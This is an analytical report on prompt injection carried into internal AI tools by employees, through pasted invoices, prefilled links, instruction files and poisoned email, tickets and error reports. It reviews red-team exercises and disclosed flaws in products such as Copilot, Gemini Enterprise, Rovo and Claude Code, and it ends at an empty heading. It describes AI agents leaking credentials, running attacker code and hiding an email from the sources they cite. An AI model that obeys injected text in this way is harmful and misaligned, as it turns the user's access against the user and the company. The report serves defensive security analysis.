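# Employees as unwitting carriers of injected instructions into internal AI tools

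## How an outsider's text becomes an instruction to an internal tool

Prompt injection is text that makes an AI model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. The term dates from 2022, when developers were starting to build products on large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. An attacker can do this without a password or a bug in the program code, sometimes with just a few sentences placed where the model will read them.

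Many companies now give their staff an internal AI tool, an assistant or agent that only staff can use and that can reach company data or systems. (An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as sending email, running code or querying a database.) Staff spend much of their day on things outsiders wrote, such as customer complaints, job applications, tenders and bills. When an employee pastes one of these into the tool, or asks the tool to read it, the outsider's words, including any instructions in them, reach a tool the outsider cannot use. An employee who unknowingly brings an outsider's instructions to an AI tool in this way is a carrier.

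### One stream of text

A chat model receives the whole conversation as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The operator's standing rules come first, followed by the user's request and then any documents or search results the task calls for. Developers wrap each part in tags that mark its role. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that these tags also indicate which parts take priority. The operator's rules take priority over the user's request. The model should use tool output, which is content a tool returns to it, such as a fetched email or a search result, to inform its answer, but should not follow instructions contained in it.

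Developers train models to respect this ranking, but the tags are tokens in the same stream as everything else, and no separate mechanism stops a model from acting on a sentence under the wrong tag. Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which pass the form's contents separately so that the database can't interpret them as a command.

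A 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and compares the flaw to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, agrees about the cause but thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads web developers to expect a full fix. He argues that inside a model there is only ever the "next token", so training it to favour instructions, or marking some text as data, imposes a distinction that the technology itself does not make.

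Ye and colleagues found that a model treats a passage as a request largely because of how it sounds. They trained classifiers on models' internal activations, using identical passages wrapped in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the tag. When text was written like a user's message but tagged as tool output, the classifiers mostly identified it as a user's message. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted) rose from 2% in the group with the least confusion between tool output and user messages to 70% in the group with the most.

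### Who wrote it and who sent it

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, first posted in February 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for prompt injection placed in content the model reads, such as an email, document, ticket or web page. Early accounts of prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant on GPT-4, gave it prepared content, and asked it to check for new email. One message led it to look up the user's contacts and send the same message to all of them. They also steered Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, with a web page open in the user's browser. They demonstrated these attacks but did not measure how often such attacks work, though they remark that their injections often worked on the first draft, even with spelling mistakes.

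The paper sorts injections by how they are delivered. Some are placed on a public page for a search to retrieve, and others are emailed to an assistant that processes the inbox. Another heading, "User-Driven Injections", covers tricks that get users to enter the text themselves. As an example, a later revision of the paper cites an April 2023 exploit by the software engineer Roman Samoilenko, described in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. When a visitor copied a passage from a prepared web page, the attacker's instructions were copied with it. Once the visitor pasted the passage into ChatGPT, data from the chat could leak to an outside server.

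The user copied an ordinary-looking paragraph, so the warning about "reckless copy-pasting" in Samoilenko's subtitle is harsh. SecurityWeek reports that another researcher, Johann Rehberger, independently found the same flaw that spring, and that it could also be triggered without pasting, by asking ChatGPT to summarise a prepared web page. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) later wrote in a post on the exploit that mitigation began only in December of that year.

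User-driven injection also has a harmless version, familiar in schools. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) mentions instructors who slip odd instructions into an assignment description to catch students who hand the whole description to a model. These students unwittingly carry the instructions to the model.

Pasted text is hard to classify because most definitions distinguish direct from indirect injection, and it has features of both. NIST calls an injection direct when the attacker is the system's primary user, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre describes the attacker typing the instructions into the chat. A student who pastes an assignment is not an attacker, so the injection isn't direct. NIST's account of indirect injection requires that the attacker be able to alter outside material that the model will take in. That fits only partly, because the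 attacker wrote the material but it reaches the model as the user's own message. Under David C's looser definition, an attacker with no direct access writes something that the system ends up processing as an instruction, so pasted text counts as indirect.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has used the term "direct injection" in two ways. Its developer documentation reserves the term for a user who deliberately crafts inputs to manipulate the application, and calls the injection indirect when a trusted user has the model process a third party's content. But *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) calls an exercise in which a researcher phished an employee into running a malicious prompt "direct", because the instructions arrived through the user.

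Either usage is defensible. One classifies an injection by who wrote the text, and the other by the channel it came through. Both tests give the same answer for an ordinary malicious user or an ordinary poisoned web page, so nobody notices that there are two. They give different answers when an employee pastes in an outsider's text, because the author is outside the company but the channel is a member of staff. A clearer name for this case is user-carried injection, meaning injected text that enters through the employee's own message, by pasting, uploading or opening a prepared prompt.

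### One invoice, three routes

Suppose a building firm gives its staff an AI accounts assistant that can read a shared mailbox and the purchase ledger, and can send email. An invoice for ventilation filters arrives from a regular supplier's address, with the correct quantities and total. But someone has broken into the supplier's mailbox and added a request to the invoice for any AI model that processes it to collect the payment details of the firm's other suppliers and send them to an outside address.

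A clerk opens the invoice, copies the text into the assistant and asks whether the total agrees with the purchase order. The clerk could read every word of the invoice, but people paste documents into assistants in large part to avoid doing that. The clerk has to decide whether the invoice looks genuine and whether to give it to the assistant, but accounts payable work doesn't involve checking whether an invoice contains a request to a machine.

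After the clerk pastes the invoice, it is part of the clerk's message and carries the user's tag. Its provenance, the record of where the text came from and who wrote it, is lost. The model sees only a short question followed by something laid out like a bill. A capable model can often infer from this that the question is the request and the bill is material, but the invoice's author controls the invoice's layout and phrasing. Better tracking of tags would not help, because the tag correctly records that the user sent the text.

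Uploading the file may be somewhat better, if the product marks its contents as a document separate from the message. A ready-made prompt is worse. If the intruder had emailed the clerk a prompt for "reconciling" the invoice, the intruder would have written the whole message and the clerk would only have decided to run it.

The clerk could instead ask the assistant to read and check this morning's invoice from the filter supplier, without ever opening the attachment. The clerk then sees only the sender's name, the subject line and the assistant's answer, and has judged the email worth processing without seeing the invoice's text. This case is clearer for the system, though, because the invoice arrives as tool output, with a tag that ranks it below the clerk's request, and the software has a record that it came from an outside email. If the assistant still sends the payment details, the model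 has made the error Ye and colleagues measured, which is mistaking tool output for a user's words.

The invoice can also have no effect for weeks. Somebody files it in a project folder. The next quarter, the finance director asks the assistant what the firm has spent on ventilation this year, and the search returns a dozen documents, including the invoice. The director sees a figure and perhaps a list of sources, but has never made a decision about the invoice or had reason to know it exists. The carrier is whoever filed it, or nobody if the mailbox feeds the folder automatically. The assistant is working with the director's access, which is probably wider than the clerk's.

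Stored text can also be informal. Some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack, the workplace chat service, so an agent may pick up a message that an employee posted for colleagues. Advice to staff about what they paste could help the clerk with the invoice on screen, but it cannot help the director, who never had an opportunity to apply it.

Injected instructions may succeed more often when they arrive in the prompt than when they sit in a source document. Watson and colleagues offer a rough comparison from 3,000 injection trials, in which five models produced industrial paperwork from synthetic source files, including procurement records drawn from supplier submissions. Injections at the end of the prompt succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 57.0% for those inside the source document. This gap would be expected if models give more weight to text that comes with the request, but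 position alone could account for some of it, because the injections in the prompt always came last while the others lay at random points in a document. The choice of model mattered far more than the route. The average success rate was 89.7% against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 10.7% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

### Whose authority the tool uses

The accounts assistant is internal because of who can log in to it and what it can reach. NIST's list of attacker capabilities separates query access, the ability to send inputs to the model, from resource control, the ability to change the documents or web pages the model will take in. A staff-only login denies outsiders query access but not resource control. The firm can't solve this by refusing all documents from its suppliers, because it needs them to pay the suppliers.

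The reach of internal AI tools has been growing. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access was now routine.

Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy, meaning a program misled into using its authority for someone else. The phrase comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. The customer billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write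 its debugging output to that file. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write in that directory and let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The compiler ran with both its own permissions and those of the user who ran it, and it had no way to specify which applied to a given file. Hardy favoured using capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a token for the output file, and a user who has no token for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it. In the building firm, the assistant would similarly receive, along with the clerk's question, permission to read one invoice and one purchase order, and no permission to send email.

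The invoice case is similar to the Tymshare case but differs in two ways. At Tymshare, the compiler's user caused the trouble by using the compiler's authority, whereas in the invoice case a stranger uses authority that belongs largely to an honest user. The compiler also received the file name in a place set aside for file names, so engineers always knew which input to distrust, but a language model works out what to do from the same text that an attacker may have helped to write. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and, instead of promising a repair, advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. David C adds that a language model may not be suitable for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

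This makes it hard to place the trust boundary, the line in a system's design where content stops being trusted and must be checked or restricted. All three versions of the invoice get past the login, which is the obvious boundary for an internal tool because it separates staff from everyone else. A designer can draw another boundary around tool output, which covers the email the clerk asked the assistant to read and the file the director's search returned. To cover the pasted invoice, a boundary would have to divide the clerk's own message, separating the question from the invoice text.

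## Case reports in which an employee delivered the prompt

In February 2026 a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt to paste, with a "can you run this for me?" request. The employee ran it in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which runs on the user's computer and can reach its files, command line and network connection. Most of the prompt read like routine task instructions, but the setup steps included a request to read the file that holds the user's login keys for Amazon's cloud service and send its contents to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the keys out in 24 runs.

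This was a red-team exercise, in which people play the attacker with the company's permission. The employee wrote none of the message, as with the ready-made prompt for reconciling the invoice.

All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the figure measures how reliably that prompt worked once someone ran it. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to over 99%. Anthropic doesn't say how many employees received such an email and ignored it or wrote back to ask what the prompt was for.

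### A request that came from the user

Many defences against prompt injection compare what an agent does with what its user wanted. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent reads a web page containing an injection and then tries to upload the developer's cloud keys. A classifier, a model that sorts text or actions into acceptable and suspicious, can flag the upload because the developer never asked for it. In the exercise, however, the upload was one of the steps in the user's own message. Anthropic writes that its model-level defences "anchor on user intent" and that a classifier therefore had nothing anomalous to catch.

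Anthropic can also inspect tool output before it reaches the model, but this inspection did not apply to the pasted prompt either, because the prompt did not come through a tool. Engineers can therefore use Anthropic's label "direct" to identify which checks the text bypassed.

A company that looked only at standard test scores would badly underestimate what this prompt could do. Anthropic reports that on Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that measures susceptibility to prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Anthropic doesn't name the model used in the February exercise, so a difference in models may explain part of the gap between 0.1% and 96%.

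The claim that there was nothing to catch is slightly overstated, because sending cloud keys to an unfamiliar address is suspicious whoever asks for it. A classifier could assess that action without considering the user's intent. Such a check would raise false alarms, since developers have legitimate reasons to read credential files and send data to outside services. Anthropic reports no trial of one on this prompt. It concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, namely egress controls that block the upload and file restrictions that keep the keys out of reach.

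InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) presents the exercise as evidence against relying on either user approvals or classifiers. That may be right, but Anthropic's description of the exercise doesn't mention whether Claude Code asked the employee to approve anything.

Afterwards, staff shared the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that the internal agents that read Slack could now pick it up as tool output, without anyone pasting it. Staff added a canary string to the thread, a distinctive piece of text that would help them notice if an agent read the message but couldn't stop the agent from acting on it. Anthropic doesn't report any agent acting on the prompt.

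The people who posted the prompt knew what it was, but they became possible carriers because they thought of Slack as a place where colleagues read things. Someone investigating a suspicious email could easily become one too by attaching the email to a ticket that an agent reads.

### Would a contractor have done the same?

Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script "would have done the same thing". It describes no test on contractors, so the comparison is a guess, though some evidence supports it.

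In a technique called ClickFix, an attacker tricks someone into copying a malicious command and running it on their own computer. Embrace The Red's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), slides from a security talk, calls ClickFix an ongoing threat to the industry and names five hacking groups that use it, including APT28, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. Evoke Security's *PromptFix* treats Anthropic's exercise as a version of the same trick, with a prompt in place of the command.

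But a ClickFix victim often can't tell what the command does. A contractor working through the researcher's script by hand would have to open a file of keys and then send the keys to an outside address. At either step, the contractor could stop and ask the client whether this was intended. Some contractors, perhaps most, would carry on, but nobody has counted. The employee's behaviour doesn't show what a contractor would do, because the employee handed the script over without performing the steps.

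Anthropic's usage data offers a rough substitute. Users approved about 93% of permission requests from Claude Code, and they paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. A person asked to approve the upload might therefore have approved it. However, most permission requests are presumably harmless and right to approve, so the 93% doesn't show how often people approve a request to send their keys to a stranger.

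The comparison also leaves out access. A company would not normally give a new contractor an employee's cloud keys, but Claude Code was running on the employee's machine and could read them. Companies reduce the risk from a gullible contractor by restricting what the contractor can open, which works whether or not the contractor notices anything odd. Anthropic's sentence is unproven as a prediction about people, but it is more persuasive as a reason to limit an agent's access the way a company would limit a contractor's.

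### Links that fill in the prompt

An attacker can save an employee the effort of pasting a prompt by supplying a link. Anyone can share a prompt for Claude.ai, Anthropic's web assistant, through a link that opens a new chat with the text already in the message box. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) reports that researchers at Oasis Security, a company that sells access management for AI agents, found that such a link could also carry text that didn't show in the box. The user saw a normal prompt and pressed Enter, and Claude processed the hidden text too. Oasis's separate technical report adds that the hidden text appeared in the chat only after the user had sent it to Claude.

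The researchers also found that a flaw in Anthropic's website allowed an attacker to buy a Google search ad that displayed a genuine claude.com address but sent anyone who clicked it to the prepared chat. An employee who checked the address before clicking would have found nothing wrong with it. Advertisers can target people by industry, location, or even specific email addresses, so an attacker could aim such an ad at one company's staff.

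The attacker's access depended on which other software was connected to Claude. In an ordinary Claude.ai session with no such connections, the hidden instructions could make Claude search the user's past conversations and upload what it found to the attacker's account. If the user works with Claude, those conversations may include business plans and financial details. Where a company had connected its files or messaging systems, Claude could reach those too, and the session was in effect an internal AI tool.

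Oasis reported the flaws to Anthropic before publishing. Its account describes a demonstration by researchers and names no victims. When the account came out in March 2026, Anthropic had fixed the hidden-text problem and was still working on the other flaws. In its technical report on a later finding, Oasis says Anthropic has since closed the search-ad route too.

Luz recommends educating users about prefilled prompts and calls awareness "a meaningful first line of defense". That probably wouldn't have helped much here, because the message box didn't display the dangerous part of the prompt, so even a careful reader would have missed it. An employee could have avoided the attack only by distrusting all prefilled prompts, including those that colleagues send for good reasons.

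*PromptFiction* (Luz, 2026), published in July, describes a later finding, also a demonstration by researchers, in which the user didn't even have to press Enter. The link opened Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers, and submitted the prompt immediately. The visible part of the prompt could be a harmless request, such as help planning a trip, while the rest was out of view below it. On a standard installation, the attacker could again reach the user's conversation history. On a computer set up for coding, where Claude could read and write files, the same click could result in the attacker's code running.

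Anthropic's fix, in version 1.1.2321 of the app, holds a prompt from such a link in the message box until the user sends it. Luz writes that this puts the human "back in the loop". Giving the user a chance to read the prompt is a real improvement, but the employee in Anthropic's exercise had that chance too and launched the prompt anyway. People read a colleague's prompt to see whether it will do the job, rather than to look for injected instructions.

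### A file in the Downloads folder

Researchers staged all of the attacks described so far, but in October 2026 the company Forever Security reported one that it had not staged. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* begins with an alert from a customer's computer, where the company's software had stopped a coding agent from installing a known malicious package (ready-made code that developers add to their programs). The agent was following an instruction file in the computer's Downloads folder.

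Developers use these files, usually named AGENTS.md, to tell a coding agent how a project works, such as how to run its tests. The agent looks for one in the folder where it starts and follows its instructions. This file looked like ordinary engineering notes, with the request to install the package among them. The employee only needed to have an agent working in Downloads, and didn't have to paste anything or read the file. According to the security engineer Marc David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, Gal Weizman, one of the Forever researchers, told BleepingComputer that people run agents there to tidy the folder or deal with something they have just downloaded.

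In this real attack attempt, Forever's software blocked the installation before any code ran, and no harm was reported. To see what would have happened otherwise, the researchers tested the file on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. Most of those attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, on an isolated virtual machine. The file also led Codex to change computer-wide settings, so the attacker's command would run again in later sessions, even if the employee was working on a different project.

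The researchers wrote their own file to test Anthropic's Claude Code, designed to steal the token that keeps a user logged in. It worked about half the time. They found Claude Code harder to attack than the other product, but they tested the two with files containing different instructions, so the difference in success rates is a poor measure of which product is safer.

Nobody knows how the file got onto the customer's computer, though it may have come from a web page. Forever's subtitle claims that attackers are dropping such files into Downloads folders "From the Web", but the researchers showed only that this is possible. They built a web page that, in some browsers, saves a file to Downloads without the user's approval. Marc David notes that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save the file by default but show a download notification, while Brave asks first.

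The company's estimate of how many people are exposed has a similar problem. Forever Security says in one place that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads, but its summary for security leaders makes the much weaker claim that about half have employees who use coding agents at all. Both figures count companies, so neither shows how many employees start an agent in Downloads or how often. Forever sells protection against this kind of attack, and Marc David could not check its usage figures independently.

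The public registry npm has removed the malicious package. OpenAI and Anthropic could also change how their agents treat instruction files, although Forever argues that they have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code ran code before the user had agreed to anything. In the clearest case, it acted on a project's settings file before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and Anthropic changed the order so that the question came first. Asking first wouldn't be enough for the Downloads folder, because according to Markovic, Codex already treats it as trusted once the user has worked there. But a developer of coding agents could exclude Downloads, or ask again when a new instruction file appears.

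The weak point is that an employee decides to trust a folder based on what it contains that day, but that trust also covers any files added later. This is reasonable for a project folder that only colleagues can change, but not for Downloads, which is meant to hold files from outside.

### No confirmed breach found

A search of news reports and the wider web, current to early December 2026, found no confirmed breach that began with an employee pasting a prompt into an AI tool. The closest real attack aimed to get people to install malware, rather than to get a model to follow a prompt. TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide can be used to empty crypto wallets*, from August 2026, covers the security firm Huntress's analysis of the malware, which steals data from Mac computers. The attackers distributed it through a fake guide to installing Claude Code, which they hosted on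 a genuine claude.ai address and promoted with a paid Google ad. Oasis had demonstrated a similar way to deliver a prompt in March, with an ad that displayed a genuine Anthropic address.

The lack of confirmed cases has at least two possible explanations. Attackers may not need the prompt, since ClickFix already gets people to run malicious commands and works on employees who don't use an AI tool. Or such breaches may have happened without anyone recognising them. Anthropic warns that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. A pasted prompt would be at least as hard to spot, because the log would also show the employee asking for the upload. An investigator might well blame the employee, or conclude that someone had stolen the keys in some other way.

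Anthropic's exercise shows that a staff-only login does not always keep outsiders from instructing an internal tool, and a single success would have been enough to show this. Single cases are much worse evidence of how common the problem is, particularly when the companies reporting them choose which ones to publish, since a security firm has little reason to write about a link that did nothing.

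The risk to a company depends on how many employees run the prompt, how often the model follows it, and how often nothing blocks the result. The February exercise measured only the second of these, for one prompt. If an attacker emailed that prompt to 500 employees and one in fifty ran it, there would be ten runs. At the rate Anthropic reported, those runs would yield nine or ten sets of stolen keys if nothing blocked the uploads. If only one in a thousand ran it, the attacker would probably get nothing. Phishing trials have counted how many employees click a link in a staged email, but running a prompt for a colleague is a different act, and the rate could be higher or lower.

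## Disclosed flaws in assistants that read email, documents and tickets

If a company's assistant reads an employee's email, an attacker can send it instructions by email without persuading the employee to run a prompt. Since 2024, security researchers have published flaws of this kind in workplace products from Slack, Microsoft, Google, Atlassian and GitHub. In each case, someone could put text where an assistant would later read it, and the assistant would act on that text with access the writer didn't have. As of early December 2026, no victims of these flaws are publicly known, although emails with instructions aimed at AI tools do circulate.

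Almost all of this text reaches the model as tool output, so a trust boundary around tool output should catch it. The disclosures give some idea of how well such boundaries have worked in finished products.

### An email from any address

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the mailbox, files and chats the employee can open, and adds the most relevant passages to the model's prompt. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, an AI security start-up, found that these passages could include an email from a stranger, and that the email could make Copilot send internal data to the stranger's server. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

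*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, assumes an attacker who has no account at the company and can't query Copilot, but can send an email that gets past the spam filter. The employee uses Copilot now and then for ordinary work, such as finding information about a project. Copilot then carries out the attack using the employee's own access.

Only a company's own staff can open Copilot, and Microsoft had added other defenses besides the login. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' own account, reports that Microsoft ran a classifier to stop injections from reaching the model, removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, and limited the sites from which the chat page could load images. Aim, which discovered the flaw, got past all three defenses, and its email also led Copilot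 to leave that email out of the sources it cited, so the employee couldn't trace the answer back to the email.

Detection by the classifier was the hardest of the three tasks because work email consists largely of people telling other people what to do, so an instruction in an email is not suspicious in itself. Ravia calls detection "inherently difficult (though not completely unattainable)" and adds that good training data for such classifiers is scarce.

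The attack required less of the employee as Aim's research went on. In the first working version, the employee had to click a link in Copilot's answer. In a later one, they had to accept an invitation to a website they had never heard of. In the final version, data leaked as soon as the employee's browser displayed the answer. Aim calls EchoLeak "zero-click" because the victim never has to click anything.

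SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* describes a video from Aim in which the victim asks Copilot about a subject that the attacker's email mentions, and Copilot fetches the email in order to answer. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Copilot scans a user's email in the background, which could suggest that the attack needs no action from the employee, but in the video the victim's question prompts the fetch. The attacker doesn't have to guess the question, because Aim found that one email could be made relevant to many subjects. The employee never has to open the email, so being good at spotting suspicious messages doesn't help.

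Copilot could leak whatever was in the model's context at that moment. Ravia lists the chat history, the files and messages Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. This may be much less than the employee can open, but an employee who asks about a planned redundancy or a pending bid brings that material into the context.

Ravia calls it an "LLM scope violation" when an outsider's instructions make a model draw on internal data without the user's consent. Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that uses a more privileged program to reach protected resources, which is essentially Hardy's confused deputy.

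Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, which Gruss calls "on the (very) high side". It tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Gruss told Goldman that part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new kind of vulnerability to them. Microsoft then repaired Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June 2025. The copy of that advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the flaw as not exploited. Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the problem before customers were affected, but didn't explain in its statement how it checked.

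Aim has given two answers on whether a company could have protected itself. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. According to the FAQ on Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page, however, companies can configure Copilot to ignore external email. If the setting works as described, an administrator could have blocked this route, but the assistant would have become much less useful, for example in an accounts department, where nearly all the email worth asking about comes from outside.

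### Documents, uploaded or merely shared

The same problem turned up in Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of AI assistants for companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, Noma Security found it in June 2025 and told Google the same day. Noma published it in December under the name GeminiJack. An outsider could plant the instructions in a shared Google document, a calendar invitation or an email.

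An employee only had to run a search to trigger the attack. Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* gives the example of someone asking to see the company's budgets. The assistant retrieved an outsider's document along with the genuine ones and followed its instructions. Because the assistant had been given access to the company's Gmail, Calendar and Docs, the attacker could steal data from all three.

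Sharing permissions did not protect against this flaw. They determine whether an employee may see a document, so a document that an outsider has deliberately shared with the employee passes the check. They do not control how that document may affect a search that also returns confidential files. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that Noma calls the flaw "an architectural weakness". Google has patched it. The same weakness also affected Vertex AI Search, which Google's cloud customers use to build their own search tools.

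The employee plays a larger part in a more recent case involving Rovo, Atlassian's assistant for Jira, which tracks work as tickets, and Confluence, which holds a company's internal pages. The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack in which an employee uploads a document containing an injection and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as asked, then sends what it finds to the attacker's server. This is a user-carried injection because the employee chose the file and gave it to Rovo, much as the clerk did with the invoice.

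PromptArmor, which discovered the flaw, adds in its post *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* that Rovo didn't ask for approval and that the attack still worked after a company had turned off web search. Turning off web search didn't disable Rovo's separate tool for opening web addresses, though an administrator could reasonably have believed that it stopped Rovo from contacting outside sites.

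Two security companies reported different flaws in Atlassian's Rovo at about the same time. The one Varonis reported involved a link, and Atlassian fixed it on its own servers on 8 July 2026. For the other, which involved an uploaded document, The Hacker News mentions no patch, only the option of limiting which apps and groups can use Rovo.

### A Slack channel the victim never joined

In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* described a flaw in Slack AI, which uses a company's Slack messages to answer questions. An attacker could exploit it by posting text in a public channel, which any member of the workspace can do, and the victim didn't have to be in that channel.

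Willison (2024) describes an employee who keeps a service's secret key in a private Slack channel. When the employee asks Slack AI for the key, it finds both the key and a message from the attacker, and its answer includes a link that sends the key to the attacker if clicked. The attack requires the employee to ask for the key and click the link, and the attacker must already be in the company's Slack. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* therefore treats it as an insider attack.

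The private channel stopped the attacker from reading the key directly. But Slack AI ran with the victim's access and put the private message and the public one into the same prompt. According to Candid.Technology's *Slack AI found vulnerable to prompt injection*, Slack regarded searching public channels that a user hadn't joined as intended behaviour. This is sensible for a search feature, since someone looking for the holiday policy wants to find it wherever it is, but it also let any member post text that a colleague's assistant could read.

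Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published. A few days earlier, on 14 August, Slack AI had begun to read uploaded documents as well as messages. That probably let more people plant text, because an attacker would no longer need a Slack account. An outsider could send an employee a file and hope the employee would upload it to Slack, which would make the employee a carrier.

### Tickets, code reviews and error reports

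Companies can't tell support staff to ignore text from strangers, because reading it is their job. In Atlassian's Jira Service Management, a company's customers file tickets through a portal and its support engineers answer them. In May 2025 Atlassian released a server that connects AI models to its customers' data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving models access to data and tools.

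A month later, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) of the security company Cato Networks demonstrated an attack on this arrangement in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol*. In the demonstration, an outsider filed a ticket containing malicious instructions, and a support engineer processed it with Claude. Claude followed the instructions, collecting internal data that the outsider should never have seen and writing it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

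Waizel and colleagues write that most organisations assume a clear boundary between the outsiders who submit tickets and the staff who handle them with privileged access. In the demonstration, the outsider never used the AI connection directly, and the engineer acted as an unknowing proxy. In a post on the demonstration, Willison quotes Atlassian's promise that the server keeps data secure and within permissions. The part about permissions was true, because the model read the internal data and wrote in the ticket, and the engineer had permission to do both.

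Blocking unfamiliar websites wouldn't have helped against the ticket attack either, because the data left through the ticket itself. In EchoLeak and the Rovo case, by contrast, the stolen data had to reach the attacker's server.

Waizel and colleagues also imagine a longer attack, which they didn't carry out. An intruder takes over a partner company's email account and files a request for a new feature. A product manager uses AI to write a reply, and the model adds a link to every open ticket. The next day a tester clicks one of those links and gets malware. The product manager would have triggered the attack, but neither they nor the tester would have had much reason to think about the original request.

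Atlassian responded with a note to customers rather than a fix. In it, Atlassian calls using such AI connections "a customer-elected action" and concedes that AI models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions". It recommends giving the AI the least access it needs and requiring a person to approve anything that changes data. Approval would at least have shown the engineer the reply before it went into the ticket, but the engineer might not have read it carefully, given how readily Claude Code's users approve requests.

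On Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for storing code and tracking work, developers propose changes through pull requests, which, like tickets, include a written description for a colleague to review. In July 2026 the security company Manifold published an attack in which the description contained instructions that the reviewer couldn't see. When the reviewer asked a coding agent to look at the change, the agent could reach sensitive information using the reviewer's permissions, according to Underhill (2026) in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*. *Invisible Ink* (2026) reports that this included data from other projects.

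If a company's projects are private, the attacker would presumably already have access to one of them, for example as a contractor or through a stolen account. The attack would extend that access to other projects.

Microsoft's Azure DevOps server marked untrusted text to warn the model, but only some of its tools applied the marking. Extending it to the rest would be an improvement, but the protection would still depend on how the model responded. Ye and colleagues found that how models treat a passage depends largely on how it sounds, even when it is correctly tagged.

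In "agentjacking", an attack that Tenet Security published in June 2026, the planted text looks like an error report rather than a message from someone. Many companies use a service called Sentry to collect reports of errors in their websites and apps. Sentry has to accept reports from wherever the software is running, so an outsider can send a false one. When a developer asks a coding agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetches the false report along with the real ones and may run the attacker's code on the developer's machine.

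The attack exploited the lack of a reliable boundary between a system's own records and what people write in them. A developer may be wary of an email from a stranger, but an error log looks like the output of the company's own software. Tenet, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, explains that an agent can't verify whether an error came from a real crash or from an attacker. Sentry's connection only supplied the text, and the agent did the damage with its separate ability to run commands, so neither tool looked especially dangerous alone. Sentry acknowledged the report but declined to change the underlying design.

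Tenet also tested more widely than the other researchers. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* reports 2,388 exposed organisations and more than 100 agents that acted on injected errors in controlled tests, including some at real companies. The agent count is more informative because Tenet found the exposed organisations through Sentry's public interfaces, and that search can't show how many of them have developers who connect a coding agent to Sentry.

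### An agent that nobody was talking to

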